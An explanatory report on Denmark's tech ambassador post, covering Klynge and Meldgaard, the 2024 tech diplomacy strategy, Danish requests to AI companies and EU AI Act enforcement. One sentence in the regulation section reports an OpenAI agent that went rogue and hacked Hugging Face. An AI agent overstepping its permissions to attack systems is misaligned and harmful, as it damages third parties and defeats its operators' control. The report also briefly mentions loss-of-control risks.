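# Denmark's tech ambassador on generative AI, AI companies and AI regulation

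## The office and the people who speak for it

Denmark's tech ambassador represents the Danish government to technology companies and in international talks on technology. Denmark created the post in 2017, before any other country had one. The ambassador works for the foreign ministry, which calls the job tech diplomacy, or "TechPlomacy". This means treating technology as foreign and security policy and talking to large companies directly, much as an embassy talks to its host government. Casper Klynge held the post from 2017 to early 2020. Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard followed in August 2020 and stayed for six years, so almost everything a Danish tech ambassador has said about ChatGPT and its successors comes from her.

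Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier AI companies, meaning they build the most capable models. A general-purpose AI model can serve many different uses, from drafting a letter to writing software. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, sorts uses of AI by risk and sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. It applies in all member states, including Denmark.

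### Why Denmark created the post

Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the plan in January 2017. He said companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", a remark that The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017) repeated that May. The reasoning was that a state sends ambassadors to the powers whose decisions matter to it, and some companies now matter as much as states do, so Denmark should send them an ambassador too. This case rested only on the claim about influence, which few people in 2017 would have disputed. One can object that a company has no territory, signs no treaties and must already obey the law wherever it sells, but these points do not contradict that claim.

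Samuelsen was more specific in a Washington Post interview, which Vanian (2017) summarised for Fortune in *Denmark to Appoint a ‘Silicon Valley Ambassador’*. He said the post was "definitely not going to be symbolic" and that he wanted some influence on the companies' agendas, jobs for Denmark, and answers about privacy, given how much personal data the companies held. Facebook and Apple had recently agreed to build data centres in Denmark, and a Facebook executive said the one in Odense would create about 150 jobs. Almost six years before ChatGPT was released, Samuelsen listed artificial intelligence first among the technologies that were already "part of our daily life in Denmark".

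Those aims conflict somewhat, because the same diplomat was to seek Facebook's investment and question the company about its use of data. Ambassadors to countries routinely do both, and Klynge described the new work as an extension of the old. In SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017), he explained that Danish diplomats would continue to deal with countries and organisations in the traditional way and would add relations with companies.

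### The holders of the post

Klynge was Denmark's ambassador to Indonesia when the ministry named him tech ambassador on 26 May 2017. He left at the end of February 2020 to work for Microsoft, one of the three companies Samuelsen had used to justify the post. According to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*, he had indicated to the newspaper Politiken that he found it difficult to have meaningful discussions with the tech companies. A government has to receive foreign ambassadors if it wants its own received, but a company isn't under that pressure.

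Jeppe Kofod, by then the foreign minister, decided to relaunch the post. He wanted a new strategy, a "tech version 2.0", and a more goal-oriented effort to make the tech giants good citizens of the global community. He picked Anne Marie Engtoft, who at 33 became the youngest ambassador in Danish history. She appears as Engtoft Larsen in older documents and Engtoft Meldgaard in later ones. She came from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, where she had worked on getting companies, governments and civil society to bring new technologies into responsible use. Before that she had been a political adviser in the Danish parliament and had sat on the board of the Danish Consumer Council, according to the foreign ministry's *Meet the Ambassador*. The Danish embassy in Beijing introduced her on 25 August 2020 as an ambassador who would live in Silicon Valley and work globally,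 including in China, Ruengchinda reported in *The Danish Embassy in China is looking forward to work*.

Three years later, on 1 August, she moved to Copenhagen. The ministry's announcement, *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, doesn't give the year, but it must be 2023. It mentions a "newly opened" EU office in San Francisco, which the EU decided to open only in July 2022, and a forthcoming Danish strategy, which appeared in May 2024 as *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (below, the 2024 strategy). The ministry argued that supply chains, security and regulation now reached far beyond the American West Coast, and it wanted the ambassador closer to Brussels and freer to work in Asia and Africa. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the foreign minister, said that technology issues played an ever-growing role, "particularly in EU".

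Meldgaard added that the dialogue with the American companies had reached "a level of maturity" at which her staff in California could handle the daily work. This is much more positive than what Klynge had told Politiken, though Meldgaard was assessing her own office. The timing is also a little odd. When the ministry announced that it was moving its ambassador away from Silicon Valley, it cited the recent breakthroughs in AI as proof that the area still mattered. It evidently expected Denmark to get more done on technology through other governments than by having its most senior tech diplomat live near the companies.

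Meldgaard left the post in August 2026. On 7 September, Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026) reported that she had started three weeks earlier as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company that works on light-based quantum technology and grew out of research at the Niels Bohr Institute. In its organisation chart of 5 August, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2026) still listed Meldgaard as head of its Techplomacy department. By 21 August, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2026) listed Louise Lund Henneberg instead, marked "acting". Official and conference pages that still call Meldgaard the ambassador are out of date.

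Henneberg is a career diplomat who has served at Denmark's representation to the EU. Before she took over, she was acting deputy director of the ambassador's office, and earlier she led the ministry's International Quantum Hub, according to V2 Security's conference profile *Louise Lund Henneberg*. There is no known announcement of a permanent successor, and no known public statement on AI by Henneberg.

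Both full holders of the post left it for jobs in the technology industry. Klynge's move is the more awkward, since he joined a company he had been sent to deal with. Meldgaard joined a small Danish firm in a field that her own strategy had made a priority.

### How the office works

Techplomacy is an ordinary department of the foreign ministry, under the state secretary for foreign policy and alongside the departments for security policy and economic security. It was already on the ministry's organisation chart in January 2024, a few months after the ambassador's return (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, 2024). Its staff work in Copenhagen and Silicon Valley. An older ministry page, *Team*, shows that the office once had people in Beijing too.

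The ambassador's deputy in February 2026 was Ditte Bjerregaard. Tekna's *Lessons from Denmark* (2026) introduced her to a Norwegian audience as a diplomat with long experience of export control, investment screening and the Arctic. She was also acting tech ambassador for a time during Meldgaard's term, and another conference page, IDSF's *Speaker Profile*, lists her under that title. Remarks by "Denmark's acting tech ambassador" may therefore be Bjerregaard's or Henneberg's, depending on the date.

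The chief AI adviser is Nikolaj Munch Andersen. In its 2024 strategy, the ministry promised to recruit an AI specialist with "deep technical understanding", and Andersen fits that description. He has a master's degree in cognitive science and a background in language technology, and has co-authored papers at NeurIPS and EMNLP, two leading research conferences. He works on the direction of AI policy in Denmark and abroad, including talks with companies and other governments, according to Techritory's *Nikolaj Munch Andersen*. His AI background seems to be an exception in the office, at least near the top. Judging by their careers, Bjerregaard and Henneberg, the two diplomats who have stood in for the ambassador, know quantum policy better than AI policy, as Bjerregaard helped set up the quantum hub and Henneberg ran it.

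*Job Opening*, the ministry's recruitment notice for a tech adviser, gives a fairly clear picture of what the staff in California do from day to day. The adviser would follow online platforms, hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres), AI and Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and turn this into foreign-policy advice for Copenhagen. Much of the job is reading, meeting people and writing reports home. Other Danish embassies and innovation centres abroad share what they learn. The ministry insists in the 2024 strategy that tech diplomacy "cannot be reduced to a single embassy or office", and it expects its trade, security and development staff to work on the subject too.

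### What the ambassador can and cannot do

In *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, the ministry divides the office's work into two parts. Like any embassy, the office represents the government to companies, "raising issues, sharing concerns, and building relationships". It also tries to shape international technology policy through the EU, NATO, the United Nations and agreements with individual countries. The office does a third kind of work as well, advising Danish authorities on what is happening in the industry, and they may or may not act on that advice.

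The ambassador can negotiate on Denmark's behalf in international talks, and she can ask, argue and complain when dealing with companies. She cannot make or enforce law. The Folketing, Denmark's parliament, makes Danish law, and the member states and the European Parliament together make most EU law. If a frontier AI company turns down a Danish request, the ambassador cannot fine it or keep its model off the market.

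Her leverage is mostly indirect. She speaks for a government that votes on EU law, so a company that refuses a request now may later be legally required to comply. That gives companies some reason to listen, but a weak one, since Denmark has one vote among 27. The ministry acknowledged the limits of this work in its 2024 strategy, writing that talking to the industry must "complement" Danish and European legislation and that setting the rules for technology "remains a political responsibility" however powerful the companies become.

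The ambassador is also a civil servant, and the foreign minister answers for her. Meldgaard met the parliament's committee on digitalisation on 8 February 2024, and the next day the committee asked the minister for the ambassador's speaking notes. The minister, Løkke Rasmussen (2024), sent them about a week after the meeting, in *svar på udvalgsspørgsmål 102*. When the ambassador gives the government's position on AI, the minister is therefore responsible for what she says. Her interviews are a less certain guide to Danish policy, because she often argues in her own voice in them.

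### The foreign ministry and the digital ministry

The minister for digitalisation handles domestic matters: how Danish authorities and companies use digital technology, and what the state spends on it. Denmark's national AI plan of December 2024, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Strategisk indsats for kunstig intelligens* (2024), came from the digital ministry and aims at responsible development and use of AI in Denmark. The tech ambassador deals with foreign companies and governments. These responsibilities overlap somewhat. In the 2024 strategy, the foreign ministry planned to take part in the G20's work on the digital economy together with the digital ministry, and it promised to work with "relevant" ministries on a common European position on AI.

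The minister responsible for digitalisation has changed often. The government set up a ministry for digitalisation and gender equality in 2022 under Marie Bjerre. Mia Wagner replaced her in December 2023, but Bjerre returned within weeks. Digitalisation got its own ministry in the summer of 2024, under Caroline Stage. In June 2026 a new government took office and merged the portfolio into a larger ministry. Computerworld's *Hun er Danmarks nye digitaliseringsminister* (2026) reported on 3 June that Christina Egelund, minister for education and research since 2022, had kept those fields and taken on digitalisation.

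Computerworld also reported that day that the parliament's digitalisation committee would disappear and the business committee would take over its work. But two weeks later Computerworld's *Her er Folketingets nye udvalg for digitalisering* (2026) presented the members of a new digitalisation committee, so the change seems not to have happened, or not to have lasted.

The change of government altered very little for the tech ambassador. A chart of 4 June from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2026) still listed Løkke Rasmussen as minister and Meldgaard as head of Techplomacy. Løkke Rasmussen and Egelund both belong to the Moderates, as did Stage before her, so one party has held both portfolios since 2024. Computerworld's *Christina Egelund åbner for AI-gigafabrikker på dansk jord* (2026) reported that in August Egelund backed the building of AI gigafactories, which are very large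 computing centres for AI, and said that Denmark was ready to invest. The ambassador could pass on an offer like that but, unlike a minister, could not make it.

### The 2024 strategy

The foreign ministry built the 2024 strategy on four pillars:

- **Geopolitical engagement with the tech industry.** Danish diplomats are to keep up a direct and critical dialogue with the large companies, while also helping European technology firms to grow.
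- **Responsible governance for new and critical technologies.** Denmark is to work for international norms and rules, above all on AI and quantum technology.
- **Security policy cooperation on technology.** The ministry wants closer ties between the industry, NATO and the EU, and more joint work against cyberattacks.
- **Global norms and partnerships.** Denmark is to press for human rights online and for a strong EU voice in the United Nations, and to seek partners such as Brazil, India and Kenya.

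AI has its own chapter under the second pillar, but it also comes up throughout the others. In that chapter the ministry wrote of "powerful language models", which it said people often call generative AI, though that term usually covers image generators too. It expected the technology to make work more efficient and open new creative possibilities, but also to make it harder to tell true from false online. It wanted to address both the short-term and long-term "systemic risks" of AI, but didn't say which risks it meant or how much each concerned it.

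The ministry wrote that the companies "must assume greater social responsibility" to match their influence on society, which it called unparalleled.

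## Responsibility: what Denmark asks of AI companies

Meldgaard had explained the thinking behind that demand a year earlier. In April 2023, when ChatGPT was less than five months old, the researcher Courtney Radsch interviewed her for Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication on technology and democracy. Hendrix (2023), in *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador*, published the transcript. Her argument went roughly like this:

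1. Technology companies shape life in Denmark as much as some countries do, and perhaps more.
2. Danes can vote out a government, but they can't vote out a company.
3. Companies on the American West Coast don't have Danes in mind when they design their products.
4. Laws on technology come late, and they won't be perfect when they come.
5. So diplomats should talk to the companies now, and press them to do more than the law requires.

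The premises are all plausible. The first is Samuelsen's earlier point about the companies' influence, which Meldgaard supported with examples from her own day. She said she used their products for work, social life, news and entertainment, and that they would choose her Tinder matches if she weren't married. A power company also serves every Danish home, but it doesn't decide what people read. The premise that law comes late was also hard to dispute in the spring of 2023, when the EU AI Act was still under negotiation and offices and schools were already using ChatGPT.

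Meldgaard said of the companies, "You can't elect them or un-elect them". But if that is the problem with their power, a voluntary promise doesn't solve it, because the company still decides and can change its mind. Diplomacy might get better decisions out of an unelected company, but only law puts those decisions under people whom Danes can vote out. Meldgaard seemed to accept this, at least in part. She presented the talks as something to do "until we get there" with regulation, and said that setting limits was a job for governments. Yet she also said that Denmark had "higher expectations of their societal responsibility" than obeying the law, and she didn't suggest that those expectations would lapse once better laws arrived. They need another justification, perhaps that no law can list everything a decent company ought to do.

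These expectations are separate from legal liability. A company breaks no law by ignoring the tech ambassador, but if it breaches the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a regulator can fine it and the people it has harmed can sue. Neither Meldgaard in the interview nor the foreign ministry in its 2024 strategy proposed that AI companies should pay damages when their models cause harm. Denmark also extended responsibility beyond the developers. The *Global Digital Compact deep dive on AI and emerging technologies*, from Denmark's Mission to the UN, called for "responsibility and regulation" for everyone who develops, implements or uses the technology. On that view, a hospital that installs a chatbot shares responsibility for it with the company that built the model.

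### The demands

Meldgaard wanted companies to build AI that works well with very little information about the person using it. Someone choosing a video or buying something on Amazon shouldn't have to reveal their politics, their sexual preferences or their "deepest inner secrets". A service for adults needs to know whether a user is over 18, but not their gender, location or shopping history. She thought the industry had begun to move in this direction and praised Apple in particular.

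Radsch objected that generative AI seemed to be going the opposite way, since developers train it on enormous amounts of material scraped from the web. She also mentioned research suggesting that such models have to sacrifice either privacy or accuracy. Meldgaard replied mostly by urging caution and didn't address the trade-off. She could have distinguished what a model learns in training from what it learns about its user. A chatbot can explain a tax form without knowing who is asking, so companies could meet much of her demand without making their models worse. Training is a harder case because the scraped text contains personal details about people who may never have used the product, and a developer who removes them all has less to train on. The demand as Meldgaard put it doesn't really cover those people.

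Meldgaard also asked the companies to support small languages, both in their products and in content moderation. Denmark has six million people, and she worried that American platforms employed many moderators who read English but very few who read Danish. She thought few other countries would make Danish data sets available, so the Danish state had set up a website offering them for training AI.

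Meldgaard wanted communities to be paid for the data they supply. She was most definite about indigenous groups that provide their language for training, but thought individuals and governments should get something too. She wasn't confident that bargaining with the large companies would produce fair payment, and gave the news business as a warning. She said European publishers had begun to receive money from the platforms for their journalism, but so far it covered "maybe one journalist per news outlet per year".

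This is partly why she wanted open alternatives. If communities can run open-source software on their own data and build their own applications, they don't have to negotiate with one of "only five companies" over what it will give them. She admitted that this might sound "a bit of a utopian idea". The Danish government's digitalisation council was also worried about concentration. In recommendations that Digitaliseringsministeriet published, it wrote that a few large international companies held the data and computing power needed to develop AI, and it wanted Denmark to help keep the market open to smaller firms. Open-source software helps with only part of this, since a community that can download a model for free still needs computers to run it on.

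In its strategy, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2024) also asked technology companies to be more transparent about "black-box algorithms", meaning systems whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect, and about the data behind them. It didn't specify who should see this information or in how much detail. The data is much easier to disclose than the algorithms are to explain. A company knows, or can find out, what it trained a model on, and could publish the list, though it may prefer not to because competitors and copyright holders would be interested in it. But even the engineers who build large language models can't fully explain why a model gives one answer and not another. If the ministry had asked only for a public account of the training data, companies could have met the demand and outsiders could have checked that they had.

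### Greenlandic

Meldgaard used Greenlandic as her example of a language that the market will neglect. It is an Inuit language spoken by most people in Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark. She guessed that Greenland had 35,000 inhabitants. It has more than 55,000, but the difference doesn't matter much to her argument.

If one in ten of her 35,000 people paid 20 dollars a month for a chatbot, that would bring in 840,000 dollars a year. But some of them would pay anyway and use the chatbot in Danish or English, so adding Greenlandic would earn the company only part of that sum. The company would have to use that part to collect scarce text, pay speakers to check the answers and perhaps hire moderators. Danish is a much easier case because it offers six million fairly rich customers, and a company that handles the language badly will lose some of them to a better competitor.

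Meldgaard conceded that for small languages there "might not be a strong business model". She appealed instead to the companies' purpose, saying that they need to cover small languages if they want their technology to be meaningful to many people around the world. A company could agree and still leave Greenlandic out. Its best reason would probably be that the same effort would help far more people if spent on a poorly supported language with 20 million speakers. Denmark has a special reason to care about Greenlandic, because its speakers are Danish citizens, but it's less clear why that should matter much to a company in California.

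The demand for payment makes this worse, because companies that already lose money on Greenlandic would lose more if they had to pay Greenlanders for their data. The two demands are compatible only if someone else pays. The obvious candidate is the Danish state, which could buy the data from Greenlandic speakers and release it to everyone, as it already does with Danish. Meldgaard also hoped that generative AI could produce data that doesn't yet exist. This may help with Danish, but a model has to be fairly good at a language before it can write useful training material in it, and models weren't good enough at Greenlandic.

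She also wanted app stores to be available in Greenlandic. She said that not all the platforms offered this and that working with them on it was "a really big priority". She didn't name any company that had agreed.

### What Denmark offered and what it got

Denmark's tech ambassador has limited means of rewarding AI companies that do what she asks. Denmark publishes its language data openly, so companies get it whether or not they cooperate. Danish authorities buy a lot of software, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark advertises a small and agile government that can "test new approaches". An AI company would value such a customer, but the ambassador doesn't award the contracts. She can explain where EU law is heading, which is useful mainly to companies without lobbyists in Brussels.

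Her best offer may be access to other governments. Denmark and Australia lead a network of tech and cyber ambassadors, and every year they bring representatives of more than 30 countries to a retreat in Silicon Valley. A company that might not make time for Denmark alone has more reason to meet with that many governments at once. The drawback is that the company also gets a chance to lobby all of them.

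The ministry listed four results of its tech diplomacy in the 2024 strategy. It had persuaded all 27 EU member states to back a common digital diplomacy, got NATO to pay more attention to new technology, assembled more than 200 partners for a project on technology and democracy, and exchanged more information with the industry about cyberattacks and disinformation. These results came largely from working with other governments, though the last is a useful one with companies. None of the four is a change that a company made to an AI product, or a promise by a frontier AI company about data, languages or payment. But the strategy came out only 18 months after ChatGPT, so it would be harsh to expect many such results by then.

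### Meetings and joint projects with AI companies

Meldgaard told Radsch that the minister for digitalisation would visit Silicon Valley in about a month to tell the companies developing new AI models what a Danish politician expected of them, and to discuss the opportunities and risks. The minister, Marie Bjerre, was in San Francisco on 8 and 9 May 2023, according to the public diary of her official activities, Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Åbenhedsordning* (2023). The list of her travel costs, Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Åbenhedsordning* (2024), gives the purpose of the trip as "various meetings" and its cost as 103,713.77 kroner, including about 41,600 kroner for a reception and meeting in Silicon Valley.

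Neither document mentions a company in connection with the trip. Given the purpose that Meldgaard described, Bjerre may well have met OpenAI or Google, but the ministry's records don't confirm it or include what she asked for or what anyone promised. She met with Apple a week later, on 16 May, but the diary entry doesn't give the subject.

Microsoft's involvement is better documented. In November 2024 a group of Danish companies and public bodies published a white paper on the responsible use of AI assistants, chatbots that help employees with their work. The Danish IT company Netcompany led the group, Microsoft was a founding partner and the Danish government supported it, according to TelecomTalk's *Denmark Launches Guidelines for AI Implementation in Europe with Microsoft*. The white paper gives examples of how banks, authorities and other closely regulated organisations can use these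 assistants while complying with the EU AI Act. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Åbenhedsordning* (2024) shows that Caroline Stage, by then the digital minister, attended the launch of an "AI Whitepaper", evidently this one, in Copenhagen on 13 November. The foreign ministry doesn't seem to have been involved.

The white paper was not a success for the tech ambassador's demands. Her ministry was absent, and the guidelines cover what customers should do when they use AI. They don't commit Microsoft to collecting less data, revealing what went into its models or supporting Greenlandic. Netcompany described the aim of the partnership as "to accelerate the implementation of AI", which would serve its business of selling AI assistants. The advice can still be useful, because a Danish municipality needs such guidance to use a chatbot legally, and Microsoft knows its own products. But the white paper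 shows a Danish government helping an AI company's customers buy with confidence, which is easier than getting the company to change its products.

Stage went to Silicon Valley herself from 20 to 23 January 2025. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Åbenhedsordning* (2026), her diary for the whole year, again gives only the place. On 15 May she joined a discussion about Denmark's and Europe's digital future at an event organised by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the Alexandra Institute, a Danish research organisation. On 31 October she met Lucy Cronin, Amazon's vice president for EU public policy, and spoke at an Amazon event in Copenhagen. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta don't appear in the diary, though she could have met any of them in Silicon Valley.

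On 22 August 2025, Denmark and California signed a memorandum on climate and technology in San Francisco, where Foreign Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen and Governor Gavin Newsom both spoke at the ceremony. The Governor of California (2025) said that the state was well placed to help guide "the responsible implementation and use of emerging technology". *California, Denmark Agree to Cooperate on Climate, Technology Efforts* (2025), published by CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, summarised the terms, which include cooperation on cybersecurity, research exchanges and shared policy advice. It mentioned Denmark's ambassador to the United States and its consul general among those present, but not the tech ambassador, and it reported no meeting with an AI company. The memorandum is an agreement between governments, but it could still matter to AI companies because California can pass laws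 that bind them.

No known public record shows what Meldgaard or her staff asked of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic or Meta about generative AI, in 2026 or earlier, or how the companies answered. Talks almost certainly took place, since the ministry lists AI governance among the topics its tech diplomats work on every day. Diplomats have good reasons to keep such talks private, because companies speak more freely when they don't expect to be quoted in the press. Still, it's a little awkward for a government that wants companies to be open about their algorithms to publish so little about what it asks of them, and Danes can't judge whether the private talks achieve anything.

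### Objections to company diplomacy

Denmark may seem to grant companies the standing of states by sending them an ambassador, and Klynge's own remarks invited this objection. In Fortune's *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017), he argued that Silicon Valley's top firms had more global influence than many countries. Later, in a New York Times profile by Adam Satariano, he asked whether a country in southern Europe or Latin America really affected daily life more than the big technology platforms did.

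Meldgaard replied by separating power from legitimacy, saying explicitly that the companies lack the legitimacy of a country. Denmark can recognise that Google is powerful without conceding that it has a right to govern anyone. This answers the legal form of the objection, because a diplomat's visit gives a company no immunity, vote or exemption from Danish law. The objection is stronger as a point about symbolism. Danish diplomats have called the office a "Tech Embassy", and embassies normally go to governments. A company can enjoy the prestige of receiving an ambassador without accepting the duties that Denmark thinks should come with it. But the companies were enormously influential before 2017, and it's hard to believe that a small Danish office added much to their influence.

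A more serious worry is that requests without sanctions achieve little. The National's *How Casper Klynge is reinventing diplomacy as the world's first tech ambassador* reported that Klynge had met with scepticism. Klynge, who had spent 18 months on reconstruction in Afghanistan and two years running a crisis mission in Kosovo, told Satariano that Silicon Valley might be his toughest posting yet. In a speech to a parliamentary committee that the Folketinget published during its 2023–24 session, a minister said that Denmark could not regulate the tech giants or hold them to account alone, and had to fight through the EU.

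The ministry's reply that diplomacy complements law leaves open how much diplomacy adds. Meldgaard's best example of a company behaving better was Apple's attention to privacy. She gave the GDPR part of the credit for the industry's new interest in privacy, and noted that Apple's customers had responded well to it. Law and the market both helped, so it's difficult to see what diplomacy contributed.

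Her other examples suggest that laws don't always work either. When Australia moved to make Meta pay for journalism, Meta briefly cut off most Australian news on its platform. European publishers did get paid, but each received only enough to fund one journalist. If laws can achieve so little, an ambassador who can only make requests should expect less, at least when granting them would cost the company money. She has a better chance with inexpensive things the company has overlooked, such as translating an app store.

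Within four years of leaving the post of tech ambassador, Klynge was helping to advise the Danish government on AI. He had gone first to Microsoft and then to Dansk Erhverv, a Danish business association. Papers from Digitaliseringsministeriet for a February 2024 meeting list him as the association's deputy director and as a member of the government's digitalisation council, alongside André Rogaczewski, the head of Netcompany. The agenda included approving the council's recommendations on AI.

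No evidence has emerged that Klynge went easy on Microsoft while he was ambassador, or that Meldgaard favoured Sparrow Quantum. The objection stands without it, because diplomats who hope to work in the industry have a reason not to annoy it, and outsiders can't tell whether this influenced them, particularly when the talks are private. In its defence, the ministry needs people who understand technology, and it said in the 2024 strategy that it wanted more experience from research and industry. Such people will move between government and industry throughout their careers, and the ministry would recruit fewer of them if it forbade this. A waiting period before former ambassadors could join a company they had dealt with would remove most of the suspicion, with fairly minor drawbacks. It would have delayed Klynge's move, but probably not Meldgaard's.

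## Regulation: caution, the EU AI Act and European competitiveness

Meldgaard saw company diplomacy partly as a stopgap until Europe had proper laws on AI. In the April 2023 interview that Hendrix published, she also said that, in the meantime, it was "a good time now to slow down a little bit".

Her reason was the pace of European lawmaking. The 27 member states were still negotiating the EU AI Act, and she said that they couldn't and shouldn't write such a law in days, weeks or even months. Each government has its own procedures, and civil society needs time to take part. The process is slow, she said, "because we designed it that way". She argued that because lawmakers can't hurry, the rapid spread of the technology has to slow down.

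The history of the AI Act supports this defence of slow lawmaking. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, without separate rules for general-purpose models. If the member states had rushed it through in 2022, Europe would have had a new AI law that barely covered ChatGPT. But Meldgaard conceded later in the interview that Europe had been "a little too slow" in regulating technology companies. The two remarks are compatible if she meant that Europe had started late but should still take its time.

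### Comparison with the pause letter

A month before the interview, thousands of people had begun signing *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly, but they weren't asking for a halt to AI development in general.

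Meldgaard didn't take a position on the letter when Radsch brought it up. She wanted society to hold back from some uses of generative AI until governments had set limits, but didn't specify a period or a level of capability. Unlike the letter, her request would have allowed a laboratory to train a much larger model. The letter would still have allowed the laboratory to sell GPT-4 to welfare offices across Denmark.

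When the ambassador said it was time to slow down, she wanted people to ask how to integrate the technology into society, and everything she then proposed concerned its use. She was pleased that people were trying ChatGPT for themselves. Her call to slow down could be read a little more broadly, because she had just mentioned the "massive expansion" of powerful models.

The motives differed too. The signatories feared that humans might lose control to "nonhuman minds", while Meldgaard worried about deepfakes, jobs and citizens who receive a decision from a machine. But the signatories also wrote that such choices must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", which is very close to her complaint that Danes can't vote out a company.

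### Warehouses and welfare offices

Meldgaard had no objection to a company using GPT-4 to save energy in its warehouse, but she wanted much more care with welfare benefits and legal matters. She said a court can't rely on an AI decision alone; someone must be able to explain the decision, and a human must review it. In other cases she wanted several rounds of approval, or no AI at all.

The division makes sense because the mistakes have such different consequences. A company whose model makes a mistake in the warehouse pays for some extra electricity and will probably notice, whereas a mistake in a benefits case may leave someone unable to pay the rent without ever learning why. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives nearly the same reason for the law. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so an applicant for a public benefit may be unable to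 tell whether the system treated them unfairly.

Denmark could apply caution where Meldgaard most wanted it without waiting for the EU. The Danish state and municipalities run the welfare system, and they can decline to let a chatbot decide cases. Meldgaard made a similar point when she said that a human being decides whether a citizen talks to a doctor or to ChatGPT. Newspapers and law firms are harder to slow down because they decide for themselves whether to use chatbots, and their competitors may not wait.

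Her two conditions are also harder to meet than they seem. If the demand for explanation is read strictly, it would rule out large language models in benefits decisions, since not even their developers can meet it. A looser reading would require caseworkers to give reasons that stand up without the model, so they would have to review each case themselves. A caseworker with five minutes per case and a recommendation already on the screen will mostly approve the recommendation.

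The larger difficulty is that warehouses and welfare offices use the same model, GPT-4. Rules about use apply to the company or authority that uses the model, but a municipality can't inspect the training data or repair a fault that OpenAI built in. Some dangers also don't come from any permitted use. A model that helps a warehouse write software may also help a criminal hack into a warehouse's systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported an even clearer case, in which an OpenAI agent had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meldgaard's division of uses into acceptable and sensitive ones wouldn't have prevented that. She had noticed that the new models were "coming close to general purpose technology", but she didn't say what this meant for the division.

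### How the AI Act treats general-purpose models

The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has both kinds of rule. It sorts uses into four levels of risk. Most uses, like the one in the warehouse example, carry little or no risk. Tools for sorting job applications are high-risk, as are certain uses that decide who gets essential public services. A few practices, including social scoring, are banned.

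Companies that provide general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever their customers do with the models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights. So OpenAI has duties for its model, and a municipality that uses the model to assess benefits claims will have further duties for that use.

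This goes well beyond Meldgaard's division. The duty concerning loss of control addresses a worry of the pause letter's signatories, but it does not pause AI development. The published training summaries give Denmark part of the openness that its foreign ministry had been requesting from companies.

The AI Act's duties for model providers have applied since August 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. For the first year, the Commission couldn't punish providers that failed to meet these duties.

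### Enforcement since August 2026

That changed on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now:

- demand information and documents from a provider of a general-purpose model;
- demand access to the model in order to evaluate it;
- order the provider to correct faults or reduce risks;
- restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled;
- fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

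WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the Commission gained enforcement powers over the banned practices on the same day. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it makes no difference where a company is headquartered, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its other powers where these aren't sufficient. The dialogues resemble the tech ambassador's work, except that the Commission can also impose fines. The Commission may have too few staff, though. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people, which isn't many for examining the models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other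 providers.

National authorities are responsible for supervising most other AI systems. New transparency rules also took effect on 2 August, requiring chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI and deepfakes to carry a label. Four days later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still hadn't decided which authorities would enforce these rules. The previous government had proposed a bill, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The Ministry of Research, Education and Digitalisation said it expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

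Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, objected that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry pointed out that companies can't put off complying until the next parliamentary year, so they should be able to expect an authority to advise them. Both are right, and the gap is embarrassing for a country that presents itself as a leader in responsible technology. The digital ministry, not the tech ambassador, was responsible for closing it.

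### Competitiveness in the 2024 strategy

EU lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act by the time the 2024 strategy appeared. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark was proud of European lawmaking but wrote that "it is not enough to be those who make the rules". It wanted Europe to have a stronger technology industry of its own. Denmark would work through the EU to reduce "burdens and costs for companies", enlarge the internal market and promote joint research, especially in the run-up to and during its 2025 EU presidency.

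The ministry had good reason to worry. It published a list of the world's 30 largest technology companies, of which 22 were American and only three were European (ASML, SAP and Arm), none of them known for building AI models.

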